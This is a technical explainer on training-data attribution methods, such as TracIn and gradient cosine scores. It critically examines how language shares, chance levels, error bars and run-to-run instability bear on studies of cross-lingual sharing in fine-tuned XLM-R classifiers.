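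$$\text{BIF}(z_i, z_{\text{test}}) = -\operatorname{Cov}\big(\mathcal{L}(z_i, \theta),\, \mathcal{L}(z_{\text{test}}, \theta)\big)$$

The minus sign follows Koh and Liang's convention, so helpful samples have negative scores unless the sign is flipped. The nudges come from noisy training steps with a pull back towards the original parameters, so they move the parameters far in directions where the loss is flat and hardly at all where it is steep. This accounts for curvature without inverting a matrix. Where the classical formula is valid, the covariance agrees with it to a first approximation.

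Kreer and colleagues can compute these scores for single tokens. In the language model Pythia-2.8B, they found strong links between words and their translations, such as "She" and "elle". They also normalise the covariance, dividing it by the spread of each loss to get a correlation between −1 and 1. When checked against retraining, the scores did about as well as EK-FAC on an image classifier but less well on a small fine-tuned language model. Kreer and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the difficulty of sampling the nudges properly. The chosen strength of the pull also changes what the score means, much as damping does. The conference slides by Kreer and colleagues (2026) list the choice of such settings among the method's limitations, along with a ceiling of about 3 billion parameters, which is well above the size of XLM-R base.

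## From ranked samples to a percentage for each language

With 10,000 training samples, each prediction has 10,000 influence scores. Researchers have to condense these scores to draw conclusions about languages. Choenni and colleagues take only the top-ranked samples and count how many come from each language.

### The procedure

1. Fine-tune the model on all the languages together, saving a checkpoint after each epoch.
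2. For each test language, pick test samples that the model classifies correctly.
3. For one test sample, compute the cosine between its gradient and the gradient of every training sample, at every checkpoint.
4. Add up the cosines over the checkpoints, which leaves one score per training sample.
5. Sort the training samples by score. Keep the $k$ highest as the positive top-k set and the $k$ most negative as the negative one.
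6. Count how many samples in each set come from each training language.
7. Repeat for the other test samples of that language and average the counts.

Choenni and colleagues set $k$ to 100 after a series of retraining tests. With their 25 test samples per language, five languages and five checkpoints, step 3 takes 6.25 million gradient comparisons. With the follow-up study's 500 test samples per language, it takes 125 million.

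The nearest-neighbour shortlist of *FastIF* would greatly reduce the computation, but it leaves many influential samples unscored. On an English inference dataset of more than 390,000 samples, a shortlist of 50,000 contained close to 60% of the most influential samples, and a shortlist of 5,000 contained about 20%. Both shortlists contained far more of them than a random selection of the same size would.

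For a language count, the bigger problem is that the shortlist can favour some languages over others. If the model's vectors cluster by language, the nearest neighbours of a Spanish sentence are mostly Spanish, and so is the top-k set. If the vectors of translations lie close together, the shortlist fills up with translations instead. Either way, the percentages partly reflect how the shortlist was chosen. Filtering by shared words would be worse, since a Korean sample has few words in common with a Spanish one. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) used such a filter for some experiments on English text and warns that it significantly biases the results, hiding cases where the model generalises between texts with related meanings but few shared words. Scoring all 10,000 samples gives each language the same chance to appear.

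### The language share and its chance level

Write $T_k(z)$ for the top-k set of test sample $z$, and $Z_m$ for the test samples in language $m$. The language share of training language $\ell$ is

$$S_k(\ell, m) = \frac{100}{|Z_m|} \sum_{z \in Z_m} \frac{\text{number of samples in } T_k(z) \text{ from language } \ell}{k}$$

If language had no bearing on the ranking, a language that supplies $n_\ell$ of the $N$ training samples would have an expected share, or chance level, of $100\,n_\ell/N$ percent. With 2,000 samples in each of five languages, the chance level is 20%. Removing one language from the fine-tuning data raises it to 25% for the other four. If one language is doubled instead, to 4,000 of 12,000 samples, its chance level rises to 33%.

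These percentages need to be compared with the chance level. If 65% of the top-k set for Spanish test samples comes from other languages, the ranking still favours Spanish, because chance alone would give 80%. The 35% from Spanish is 1.75 times its chance level of 20%. The shares also add up to 100%, so one language can lose share without any of its own scores changing.

### A high average and a low share

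Averaging all the scores for each language would be simpler than counting, but the two methods can give completely different results. The invented scores below are for one Spanish test sample and six training samples in each of three languages.

| Training language | Scores | Average | Share, k = 5 | Share, k = 10 | Share, k = 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 4.0, 3.6, 3.1, 0.4, −0.9, −1.8 | 1.40 | 60% | 30% | 33% |
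| French | 3.8, 2.9, 1.5, 0.6, −0.2, −1.4 | 1.20 | 40% | 20% | 33% |
| English | 2.8, 2.7, 2.6, 2.5, 2.4, 2.3 | **2.55** | 0% | **50%** | 33% |

English has by far the highest average score but no samples in the top five. At $k = 10$, half the samples are English. At $k = 18$, every sample is included, so the shares match the make-up of the training data. A small $k$ favours languages whose scores are spread out, because they supply the extremes. Spanish also supplies two of the three most negative scores, so it would lead the lists of both the highest and the most negative scores.

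Something similar happened on PAWS-X. For Spanish test samples, Choenni and colleagues report a higher average score for English training samples (0.236) than for Spanish ones (0.223), yet Spanish supplied more of the top 100. They take this to confirm that a long tail of training samples has little influence.

That is true of each sample in the tail, but may not be true of the tail as a whole. The average scores for the five training languages imply a total of about 2,090 over all 10,000 samples. If each score sums five cosines, the top 100 samples can contribute at most 500, or 24%, though the comparison is rough because these are sums of cosines. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* found a similar spread with a method that doesn't normalise gradients. In a 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of training texts (the same fraction as 100 samples out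 of 10,000) accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the prompt.

### What the percentage leaves out

The count does not reflect the size of the scores inside the top-k set. In the table at $k = 10$, Spanish has 30% of the places but 35% of the summed score, because its three samples rank high. Test samples also get equal weight in the average, however strong their matches are. The Spanish pair about Romanian rivers had three training samples with scores above 4, while the best score for another Spanish pair, about a man's membership of several professional societies, was 2.3.

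The count also doesn't reflect the combined effect of samples. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, note that two near-duplicates can each look highly influential even though adding both has roughly the same effect as adding one. They derive a correction for each pair of samples. For classifiers, it shows that the effects of similar samples overlap when their labels match and complement each other when their labels differ. Translations of the same sample share a label, so their effects overlap.

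Seen from the side of removal, the same redundancy makes a group matter more than its members suggest. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, proved this for linear regression. If the training data contains $c$ copies of a sample, removing them all changes a prediction by

$$\frac{c\,(1-h)}{1 - c\,h}$$

times as much as removing one. Here $h$ is the sample's leverage, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly a sample's own label pulls the model's prediction for it. With five copies and a leverage of 0.1, the ratio is 9. A fine-tuned transformer isn't a linear regression and translations aren't exact copies, but five versions of every sentence pair is the situation in which adding up single scores should mislead most.

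It is less clear how badly summing the scores misleads in practice. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) tested groups of up to a quarter of the training data, including groups chosen for something their members shared. The summed scores still had a consistent relationship to the actual effects of removal, which surprised the researchers. Even so, Heo and colleagues' correction made the estimates match the results of retraining substantially better on six combinations of dataset and model.

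Finally, the count covers only correct predictions, because Choenni and colleagues wanted to know which training samples had helped the model get the answer right. The model's development accuracy was 78% on XNLI and 83% on PAWS-X, so this excludes about a fifth of its predictions. It also excludes more predictions in some languages than in others. The follow-up compares the full model with versions that have parts switched off, using only test samples that both get right. On PAWS-X, the cut-down versions scored 67% in Korean and 82% in French. If accuracy on the sampled pairs was similar, this rule discards at least a third of the Korean samples and less than a fifth of the French ones.

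The percentage for each language may well be different for wrong predictions. In *FastIF*'s experiments, wrong predictions tended to have a few very helpful training samples and many moderately harmful ones. A language could therefore have most of its harmful influence on wrong predictions, which the percentages exclude.

### Translations in the same list

If the model represents a training sample and its translation similarly, their gradients point in similar directions and have similar cosines with any test gradient. The published examples show this. For the membership pair, the English and French versions of one sentence pair about festival sponsors rank next to each other, with scores of 2.08 and 2.04. Among the most negative samples, the Spanish and Korean versions of another pair score −2.16 and −2.13.

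So the 100 samples in a top-k set may represent far fewer than 100 different sentence pairs, and as few as 20 if all five versions always arrive together. Survey statisticians have a formula for the loss of information. If samples come in groups of $m$ and the correlation within a group is $\rho$, the variance of an average grows by the design effect

$$1 + (m-1)\,\rho$$

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, found that a model's score on 100 mathematics problems varied more when many of the problems were variants of the same template. The standard deviation was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 6.6 points when they were five variants each of 20 templates. A claim about the content of a top-k set, for example that 40% of it concerns reordered lists of names, would similarly be less precise if many samples in the set were variants of the same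 text.

A complete set of five translations adds exactly one sample to each language, so it doesn't show which language matters more. Suppose a top-100 set has 12 complete sets of five and 40 other samples, of which 20 are Spanish. Spanish makes up 32% of the top 100, but 50% of the 40 samples that could have favoured a language. Translations that enter the top 100 together pull every language's share towards 20%, so a share near 20% may mean only that the model ranks sentence pairs by content.

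### Error bars with 25 or 500 test samples

The safe way to estimate the uncertainty in a language's share is to compute one share for each of the 25 test samples and see how much those shares vary. This also accounts for the translations. The 100 training samples listed for a test sample all depend on the same test sentence, so the full set can't be treated as 2,500 independent observations, which would give a share of 30% a standard error of 0.9 points.

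If the shares vary between test samples with a standard deviation of 12 points (an invented figure), the standard error is $12/\sqrt{25} = 2.4$ points. By the design effect formula, a correlation of 0.06 within lists of 100 samples is enough to cause this increase.

| | 25 test samples | 500 test samples |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error if all samples were independent | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Standard error from the shares of single test samples | 2.4 | 0.5 |
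| 95% interval for one share | ±5 | ±1 |
| 95% interval for the gap between two training languages | ±8 | ±2 |

The last row is wider because a place that goes to Spanish can't go to French, so the two shares tend to move in opposite directions. It assumes a correlation of −0.25, which is what five interchangeable languages would have. On these figures, 25 test samples are enough to distinguish a 35% share from a 20% share, but not to show that French contributes 3 points more than German. Even these intervals may be too narrow, because the usual formulas assume that averages follow a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found that such formulas tend to underestimate the uncertainty with fewer than a few hundred data points.

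Averaging over test languages reduces uncertainty less than the number of test samples suggests. If a study tests the same 25 sentence pairs in five languages, it has 125 test samples but only 25 different contents. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, worked through a similar case, a test of 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages. The standard error was 0.86 points when every translation was treated as a separate question, but 1.62 points when translations of the same question were grouped.

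None of this accounts for the randomness of training, because all the test samples share one fine-tuned model. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) shows how large that problem can be in a different setting, where a language model learned a planted behaviour by reinforcement learning. In three runs with identical settings, a cosine score's performance at picking out responses containing the behaviour was 0.49, 0.62 and 0.63, where 0.5 is chance. The 0.62 fell to 0.53 on fresh responses from the same model. The follow-up found similar shares with 20 times as many test samples, which suggests that the choice of test sentences had little effect, but it didn't measure how much the shares vary between training runs.

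### Reinforcing and complementary samples

A French sample in the top-k set of a Spanish test sample may contribute the same thing as a Spanish sample, or something different. Choenni and colleagues use parallel data to distinguish the two cases. A cross-language sample is reinforcing if its translation into the test language is also in the top-k set, and complementary if it isn't. They report the reinforcing samples as a percentage of all cross-language samples in the set.

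The chance level of this percentage is low. Suppose 25 of the top 100 samples are Spanish. Each of the 75 others has exactly one Spanish translation among the 2,000 Spanish training samples. If the two selections had nothing to do with each other, the probability that this translation is one of the 25 would be

$$\frac{25}{2000} = 1.25\%$$

and fewer than one of the 75 would be reinforcing. The measured percentages lie between about 30% and 65%, so content clearly matters to the ranking.

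Labels explain part of the excess. Choenni and colleagues note that the most positive samples often have the same label as the test sample. Suppose all of them did, and half the training data had that label. The 25 Spanish samples would then come from a pool of 1,000, and the chance level would double to 2.5%, which still leaves most of the gap unexplained.

The number of Spanish samples in the top 100 also limits how many of the others can be reinforcing, because each Spanish sample has only four translations. If 25 are Spanish, they have 100 translations between them, more than enough to fill the other 75 places. But if only 10 are Spanish, at most 40 of the other 90 could be reinforcing, or 44%. Comparing a language with a low in-language share to one with a high share is therefore not quite fair.

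The word "complementary" also implies that a sample adds something different, which the definition doesn't require. If a French sample ranks 40th and its Spanish translation 103rd, the French one counts as complementary even though the Spanish one says the same thing and scored almost as high. The English and French pairs about festival sponsors would both count as complementary if their Spanish version fell just outside the set, even though they duplicate each other. Raising $k$ makes many such samples reinforcing, and at $k = 10{,}000$ all of them are.

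### One score for a whole sequence

All of this assumes that a sample has one loss and one gradient. That suits classification, where the model makes one prediction for each sentence pair. In tagging, the model labels each word, for example as part of a person's name or a place name, so a score for the whole sentence mixes many predictions.

In *Influence Functions for Sequence Tagging Models*, Jain, Wallace and colleagues (2022) tested how much this matters. They planted an artificial token in a tenth of the training samples, so that the model learned to label the word after it as a person. Then they tried to trace those labels in test sentences back to the training data. Scores for individual words always ranked a word next to a planted token first, while scores for whole samples ranked a sample with the planted token first only 26.3% of the time.

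Text generation has the same difficulty on a larger scale, because the model makes a prediction at every token. In Nautiyal's experiment, the planted behaviour was to produce a nonsense word. The gradient for that word pointed in the expected direction in all three runs, but in the gradient for the whole response, the other tokens obscured the signal from the few that mattered. Unnormalised scores also favour shorter responses because, as *LESS* reports, their gradients have larger norms. This could bias the scores by language if one language needs more tokens than another for the same content.

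Some methods can split a training text's score among its tokens. *dattri-LLM* (2026), a software library for attribution, does this for dot products and EK-FAC, and the parts add up to the text's full score. But *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* explains that a token's part doesn't measure the effect of deleting that token, because the gradient at each position also contains information from the tokens before and after it.

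For generated text, a language's percentage would reflect help with both the task and grammar. A Spanish answer needs the right fact, as well as Spanish word order and verb endings, which French samples can't teach directly. For this reason, Choenni and colleagues suspect that models rely less on other languages in tagging and generation.

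## Observed language shares in fine-tuned text classifiers

Choenni and colleagues were, to their knowledge, the first to study sharing between languages by tracing a multilingual model's predictions to its training samples. They presented the work in December 2023 at EMNLP, a conference on language technology. The model they studied, XLM-R base, was four years old by then. It is very small by current standards and isn't built to generate text, so the results describe small classifiers of that period.

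For each task they fine-tuned one model on 2,000 samples in each of five languages. Development accuracy was 78% on XNLI, 83% on PAWS-X and 90% on MARC. (XNLI's three original labels are equally common, so a model that always answered "not entailment" would already score 67%.)

The language shares come from the top 100 training samples for each of 25 test samples per language, ranked by TracIn with cosine similarity. Choenni, Garrette and Shutova (2023) report in *How Influential is Multilingual Data?*, the first version of the study, that scoring took about 13 hours per test language on an A100 graphics processor, or some 65 hours per task. Most of the original percentages can be checked against their follow-up, which used random projection and 500 test samples per language.

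### How much comes from the test language

The table shows how much of the top 100 comes from the test language. The first number in each cell is from the original study and the second is from the follow-up. The chance level is 20%. The doctoral thesis *Multilinguality and Multiculturalism* (Choenni, 2025) reprints both sets of results.

| Test language | XNLI | PAWS-X | MARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 27% / 25% | 28% / 30% | 33% / 28% |
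| French | 21% / 22% | 25% / 26% | 33% / 31% |
| German | 23% / 23% | 24% / 23% | 34% / 33% |
| Spanish | 24% / 23% | 24% / 23% | 34% / 31% |
| Russian | 22% / 24% | – | – |
| Korean | – | 49% / 44% | – |
| Chinese | – | – | 77% / 77% |

Choenni and colleagues observe that every test language relies mostly on its own data, which is true only in the sense that no other single language supplies more. This barely held on XNLI in the original study, where English tied with the test language for German, French and Russian. With 500 test samples, the test language led in all five cases, but only by 2 to 5 points.

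The paper also calls the large number of samples from other languages "strong evidence of cross-lingual information sharing". The percentage alone can't support that, because a random ranking would take 80% of its samples from other languages, and on XNLI the real ranking takes about 77%.

The content of the lists is better evidence. In one XNLI example, the German test pair says roughly "So I'm not really sure why" and "I'm sure about the reason". The top training sample, at 2.40, is a German pair in which someone doesn't know the solution and then has a perfect idea of what to do. An English pair, "yeah i don't know why" and "I know why" (2.34), and its Russian translation (2.30) rank next. In all three, a speaker denies knowing something and then claims to know it. A meaningless score would not have put these pairs at the top of 10,000 samples, and the Russian pair is entirely in Cyrillic,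 so shared spelling can't explain its rank.

Choenni and colleagues report that the models rely more on the test language on MARC than on XNLI or PAWS-X, by about 10 points. Without Korean and Chinese, which behave differently, the original in-language shares average 23% on XNLI, 25% on PAWS-X and 34% on MARC. If translation inflates the apparent sharing, as they feared, we would expect a higher in-language share on untranslated text like MARC. But MARC is also a different task, and the products reviewed differ between its languages. Machine-translating one set of reviews into all five languages and repeating the count would show how much of the gap comes from translation.

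The two sets of results agree closely, with shares differing by 1.5 points on average over all 75 combinations of task, training language and test language. For German reviews, Choenni and colleagues found 33% German and 17% English samples, compared with 34% and 19% before. The largest changes involve Chinese, whose share for the four European languages on MARC rose from 7–10% to 12–18%. Random projection could have contributed, since errors in the scores pull every share towards 20%, but the equivalent shares for Korean on PAWS-X hardly changed.

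Smaller patterns are less reliable. In the original study, French and Spanish were each other's largest foreign source on both PAWS-X and MARC, at 22% in each direction. The next language was often only 1 or 2 points behind, well within the error for 25 test samples. In the follow-up, French still had the largest foreign share for Spanish tests on both tasks. For French tests on PAWS-X, Spanish and English tied at 21%.

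### Korean and Chinese

These are the original PAWS-X shares in full. In each cell, the first number is the share of the 100 highest scores, and the second is the share of the 100 most negative scores.

| Test language | German | English | Spanish | French | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 24 / 20 | 19 / 14 | 21 / 17 | 21 / 19 | 15 / 30 |
| English | 22 / 21 | 28 / 19 | 21 / 20 | 19 / 17 | 11 / 23 |
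| Spanish | 19 / 20 | 20 / 15 | 24 / 19 | 22 / 19 | 14 / 27 |
| French | 19 / 18 | 21 / 14 | 22 / 19 | 25 / 20 | 12 / 29 |
| Korean | 14 / 12 | 11 / 9 | 13 / 11 | 13 / 12 | 49 / 56 |

Almost half of the samples in the Korean positive list are Korean, and Korean samples make up only about 13% of the other languages' positive lists. Choenni and colleagues suggest that the model processes Korean in relative isolation because it is the language least like the rest. The Chinese list on MARC has an even higher share of samples from its own language, 77%, but they don't discuss it. That figure could partly reflect the many book reviews in the Chinese data. Korean has the same sentence pairs as the other languages, so different subject matter can't explain its isolation.

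Shared vocabulary might explain why some languages are more isolated than others. XLM-R base stores 768 numbers for each of its 250,000 tokens, which accounts for about 192 million of its 270 million parameters. A sample produces gradients only for the embeddings of the tokens it contains. If the scores cover all the parameters, as the formula implies, two samples that share tokens are more likely to have a high cosine. Korean and Chinese share few tokens with the European languages. Russian also shares few tokens with the other European languages, but it is not isolated on XNLI, where Russian samples made up 22% of the positive lists for Russian tests and 17% to 19% of the lists for other languages. A different script may matter more for PAWS-X, where the model has to detect which names changed places, than for XNLI.

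Choenni and colleagues found that only about 11% of the Korean samples in other languages' positive lists were written fully in Hangul, the Korean script. An average list has 13 Korean samples, so that is one or two per list. The others mix scripts, and Choenni and colleagues suggest that this mixing might connect them to the European test samples. In one of their Korean example pairs, all the personal names (Juan, Danilo, Antonio and so on) are in Latin letters.

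We can't judge this explanation without knowing what share of the 2,000 Korean training pairs is purely in Hangul, which the paper doesn't report. If the share is 11%, mixed script gave no advantage. If it is 40%, pure Hangul pairs reached the lists at about a quarter of the expected rate. The sentences come from Wikipedia and contain many foreign names, so mixed text is probably common throughout the training set.

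Korean is also the largest contributor to the negative lists for every test language, and remained so in the follow-up. Choenni and colleagues treat this as a clear case of negative interference, but a negative score doesn't necessarily mean that a sample is bad for the model. They note in an appendix that the most negative samples often have the opposite label from the test sample. In one example, the test pair reorders a list without changing the meaning, while the most negative training pairs reorder names in ways that change it. The model needs both kinds of pair to learn the task, but learning from the second kind lowers its confidence on the first, which is enough to produce a negative score.

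Samples that closely resemble the test sample can therefore land in either the positive or the negative list, depending on their label. This would explain why Korean makes up 49% of the positive list and 56% of the negative list for Korean tests, and why Chinese makes up 77% and 49% for Chinese tests. It doesn't explain why Korean leads the negative lists for German and Spanish, since it makes up so little of their positive lists.

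Poor translation could be the reason. One of the most negative samples in the published examples is the Korean version of a pair about a man's family, which mistranslates his sisters Roberta and Christina as "his father Roberta and Christina". An error like this can turn a true paraphrase into a false one without changing its label. Training on the mistranslated pair would then counteract training on the correct versions in other languages. Choenni and colleagues don't report how many such errors there are, so this explanation, like theirs, is untested.

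The other version of that pair in the same list has a Spanish identifier, but its text is French. The counts are unaffected if the identifier is a misprint, but if French text got into the Spanish training data, some of the influence counted as Spanish in the shares is French.

### English originals and translated text

Ranking the training languages by average score gives a different order from ranking them by their share of the top 100 samples, and not only for Spanish tests on PAWS-X. On XNLI, English training samples have the highest average for every test language. For Russian tests, English averages 0.667, while Russian has the lowest average of the five languages, 0.641. On PAWS-X, English has the highest average for every test language except Korean. For German tests, English averages 0.256, German 0.244 and Korean 0.155, but English fills fewer places in the top 100 than German,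 French or Spanish.

The contrast is even sharper in MARC. Spanish training reviews have the highest average score for all five test languages, including Chinese, where they average 0.577 compared with 0.542 for Chinese training reviews. Yet Chinese supplies 77% of the top 100 training reviews for Chinese test reviews. One possible reason is that the model learns roughly what praise and complaint look like from reviews in any language, but only a Chinese review can closely match the wording of another Chinese review.

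The averages also depend heavily on the test samples. On XNLI they are about 0.43 for German tests and 0.65 for Russian ones, and the training language changes them by only a few hundredths. With 25 test samples per language, differences between rows may reflect the sentences drawn more than the languages themselves.

Choenni and colleagues attribute the English lead to "translationese", the traces that a source language leaves in translated text. English loses its lead on MARC, which contains no translations. XLM-R's pretraining data also contained far more English than most other languages, but this should have helped English on MARC too.

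The in-language shares fit this account. In both studies, English test samples in XNLI and PAWS-X rely on training samples in their own language more than test samples in the other European languages do. On MARC they don't, and in the follow-up English has the lowest in-language share of all. But the pattern could also arise without translations sounding English, because the English samples in XNLI and PAWS-X are the only ones without translation errors. Cleaner samples would have more consistent gradients, which could raise their average cosine similarity with test samples in every language. Comparing the translations with texts that native speakers wrote for the same task would help separate the two explanations.

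In their original study, Choenni and colleagues found that English contributed least to the negative lists on XNLI and PAWS-X but most on MARC. When they used 500 test samples, English remained the smallest negative contributor on both parallel datasets, averaged over test languages. On MARC, however, the English share of other languages' negative lists fell from about 22% to just under 20%, while the Chinese share rose from about 14% to just over 20%, overtaking English. The contrast between translated and native text is therefore weaker than it first appeared.

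### Repeated or new information

On XNLI, 58% to 62% of the cross-language samples in the positive lists are reinforcing. On PAWS-X, the figure is 43% to 46% for the four European languages and 31% for Korean. The negative lists have similar or slightly higher percentages.

Choenni and colleagues conclude that other languages help XNLI models largely through repetition, but more likely help PAWS-X models mainly by adding new, complementary information. They speculate that XNLI depends on meaning, which carries over between languages, so a sample that is useful in one language is useful in the others. PAWS-X also requires some knowledge of grammar, and a paraphrase can take a different form in each language.

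Results on both tasks are still far above chance. For German tests, the measured figure is about 36 times the chance level on PAWS-X and 52 times on XNLI. Even allowing for matching labels, there is a great deal of repetition on PAWS-X.

A simpler explanation for the gap between the tasks is that PAWS-X has more interchangeable training pairs. Suppose that 33 pairs suit a test sample equally well in any language. With five versions of each, there are 165 candidates for 100 places, and if a cross-language sample is selected, its translation into the test language has a 60% chance of being selected too. With 45 suitable pairs, there are 225 candidates and the chance falls to 44%. These chances are close to the measured figures for XNLI and for the European languages on PAWS-X, respectively. More than half the cross-language samples on PAWS-X would therefore count as complementary even though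 no language adds anything new in this example.

The datasets make this plausible. Choenni and colleagues mention in the first version that the top 30 for the river example all look like the top three. They say the resemblance is less obvious on XNLI because its samples are more diverse. A PAWS-X test sample may have more good matches than a list of 100 can hold.

Choenni and colleagues report only whether a translation made the top 100, but the ranks of the missing translations would show why they are missing. If the Spanish version of a highly ranked French sample usually ranks between 101st and 225th, the list was too short. If it usually ranks around 4,000th, the French sample contributed something to the prediction that the Spanish one did not.

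Korean offers the best case for complementary information. Korean tests have 49 Korean samples in their lists, so the chance level is twice as high as for German, yet only 31% of the cross-language samples are reinforcing. A European sample that helps with a Korean test therefore often has a Korean version that ranks lower. The Korean version might teach something different about grammar, or it might be a bad translation, in which case the European sample supplies something that the translation lost.

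### Changes during fine-tuning

Choenni and colleagues also ranked the samples one epoch at a time. On both XNLI and PAWS-X, the in-language share began to fall after the second epoch. They conclude that the models gradually share more between languages as fine-tuning progresses, although sharing between particular pairs of languages goes up and down.

In the follow-up, Choenni and colleagues report a similar result. The in-language share on PAWS-X converges to about 25%, except for Korean and English, which stay higher. On MARC, Chinese stays higher. They describe 25% as the most sharing the model reaches. Since the chance level is 20%, a 25% share also means that a sample's language barely affects its rank any more.

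That could happen because the model has come to treat a French and a Spanish sample alike when they have the same content. It could also happen because the scores have become noisier, since cosine similarity gives full weight to the tiny gradients of late epochs. Noise moves every share towards 20%. If the share starts at 35% and random samples fill two-thirds of the places, it drops to 25% without any increase in sharing between languages.

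Noise probably isn't the whole explanation. The cosines of the top river pair averaged 0.84 over the five epochs, so for that test sample, at least, the late gradients still pointed clearly towards similar training samples. But a list can contain a few near-perfect matches even when its lower ranks are close to random.

Choenni and colleagues compared the ranked scores between epochs with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether paired values tend to differ in one direction, and found significant differences between all epochs. But scores can shift from one epoch to the next without changing which languages rank highest, so the test doesn't show that the fall in the in-language share is real or distinguish sharing from noise.

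The percentage of reinforcing samples at each epoch would be more informative, but Choenni and colleagues give it only for the summed scores. If the model increasingly relies less on language and more on content, more translations should appear together in the top 100. The percentage should fall towards 1% if the ranking is becoming random.

### Similarity from pretraining

If XLM-R gave the French and Spanish versions of a sentence similar internal vectors before fine-tuning, French samples would appear in the Spanish top 100 from the start. They might help with Spanish predictions, but the connection between the languages would come from pretraining.

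Choenni and colleagues suggest that their results point to more universal representations than earlier work found. If that is right, the language shares may reflect what XLM-R learned before fine-tuning more than what it learned from the 10,000 samples.

One way to check would be to score samples that the model never trained on. The formula needs only a gradient, which any labelled sample has, and the study left out more than 47,000 PAWS-X training pairs in each language. An unused French pair can't have influenced the model, so if unused pairs scored as high as the third-ranked French river pair, at 4.10, a score of that size would be evidence of resemblance and not of influence. If the pairs used in training scored clearly higher, the difference would reflect fine-tuning itself. Neither study reports this comparison. Choenni and colleagues did retrain without the top-ranked samples, but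 they removed samples in all languages together, so the result can't show whether the French samples in a Spanish list mattered.

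## Experiments that change the language mix or restrict the network

Choenni and colleagues retrained their PAWS-X model, first without one of its five languages and then with extra data for one, because results from a model trained on equal amounts of each language can't show what happens when the mixture changes. In the follow-up study, they kept the data fixed and switched off parts of the network instead.

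### Leaving out Korean or Spanish

In the original counts, Korean drew least on the other languages, while Spanish was among those that drew most. Choenni and colleagues removed each of the two in turn, retrained the model on the remaining 8,000 samples, and tested it on the removed language. Accuracy was 74% on Korean and 81% on Spanish. The model trained on all five languages had reached 83% on its development data.

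Leaving out Korean removes no content, because every Korean pair still has four translations in the training data. If the original lists had identified the content that matters for a Korean test pair, we would expect translations of the 49 influential Korean samples to replace them. But only 5% of the new top 100 were translations of a formerly influential Korean sample, and the equivalent figure for Spanish was 14%. The influential samples from other languages were still in the training data, but only 4% of them reappeared on the lists in the Korean experiment and 13% in the Spanish one.

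For comparison with these percentages, translations would make up about 2.5% of a random list, since the 49 Korean samples have 196 translations among the 8,000 remaining samples. As with reinforcing samples, matching labels could double this chance level.

| | Korean left out | Spanish left out |
|---|---|---|
| New samples that translate a formerly influential in-language sample | 5% | 14% |
| Chance level | 2.5% | 1.2% |
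| Chance level if all labels match | 4.9% | 2.4% |
| Formerly influential samples from other languages that reappear | 4% | 13% |
| Chance level | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Chance level if all labels match | 2.5% | 2.5% |

Matching labels alone could therefore explain the 5% in the Korean experiment. The Spanish lists kept five or six times as much of their content as chance would predict, even after allowing for labels.

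Choenni and colleagues found this surprising and concluded that the zero-shot models barely rely on the samples that mattered before. If so, the models learned the task differently. A model trained without Korean samples has to recognise swapped names in Korean from what it learned on European sentences, and other samples may be more useful for that.

But the rankings may also change whenever the model is retrained, regardless of the data. One comparison in the original results makes this plausible. When a sample from another language was in the top 100 for a Spanish test pair, its Spanish translation was there too 44% of the time. After retraining without Spanish, the same sample had only a 13% chance of reappearing in the top 100. The top 100 was therefore far more likely to include a sample's translation than to keep the sample itself after retraining.

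The list's limit of 100 samples can't easily explain such a low figure. If many samples suit a test pair equally well, which of them make the top 100 is partly luck. But for only 13% to reappear by luck, about 770 samples would have to be equally suitable. For only 4% to reappear, the number would have to be about 2,500, or nearly a third of the training data. If that many samples were interchangeable, there would be little reason to call the top 100 the most influential.

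The obvious control is to retrain on all five languages with another random seed and compare the new top-100 lists with the old ones. Changing the seed changes the order of the data and the starting values of the classification head. If about 13% of the samples reappeared, leaving out Spanish would have made no detectable difference to the lists, but if 60% did, the model probably learned differently without Spanish. A second control could remove 2,000 samples spread evenly over the languages, to check whether the smaller training set was responsible. Choenni and colleagues report neither control, and their significance test can't replace either one because it compared scores at different epochs of a single run.

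### How much rankings vary between training runs

Studies of other models show that this instability is common. In *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, Karthikeyan and Søgaard (2021) trained small image networks to distinguish two handwritten digits (MNIST) or two letters (CoMNIST). They trained each network several times, changing only its initial parameters or only the order of the data. For each test image, they measured how much the most influential tenth of the training samples overlapped between runs. Random rankings would overlap by 10%.

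| Method | New starting values (MNIST / CoMNIST) | New data order (MNIST / CoMNIST) |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | 19% / 12% | 17% / 10% |
| Influence functions | 26% / 27% | 33% / 32% |
| TracIn with checkpoints | 56% / 63% | 79% / 70% |
| Gradient cosine, final model only | 55% / 35% | 71% / 50% |

The multilingual studies combine the last two methods by adding up cosines over checkpoints. Fine-tuning should be more stable than training from scratch, because XLM-R starts from the same pretrained parameters every time and only the small classification head starts from random values. But 100 of 8,000 samples is a much narrower selection than the top tenth, which makes disagreement more likely.

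Language shares depend entirely on the top-ranked samples, which can change even when the full rankings are highly correlated. For gradient cosine on the letters, the scores from two differently initialised networks had a correlation of 0.96, yet almost two-thirds of the samples in the top tenth changed.

Even a tiny change in training order can affect a sample's score. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *f-INE*, swapped only the first two training images of one digit. The image that originally came first had a high score before the swap and a much lower one after it. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, found that noise from initialisation and batch composition often masks the influence of a single sample. They recommend trusting attribution only for the rare pairs of training and test samples whose link is consistent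 across runs.

Language shares can remain stable even when the lists change. If one French sample replaces another, the French share stays the same. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) tested this kind of grouping on models for tabular data by adding up the scores of synthetic training tasks that came from the same generating process. The stability of TracIn across seeds and checkpoints rose only from 0.80 for single tasks to 0.84 for groups. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) found that the contributions of whole text domains followed broadly the same course across seeds in models of 160 and 410 million parameters. Changing the data order seemed to matter somewhat more than changing the initial parameters, and one run whose training went wrong had a very different pattern.

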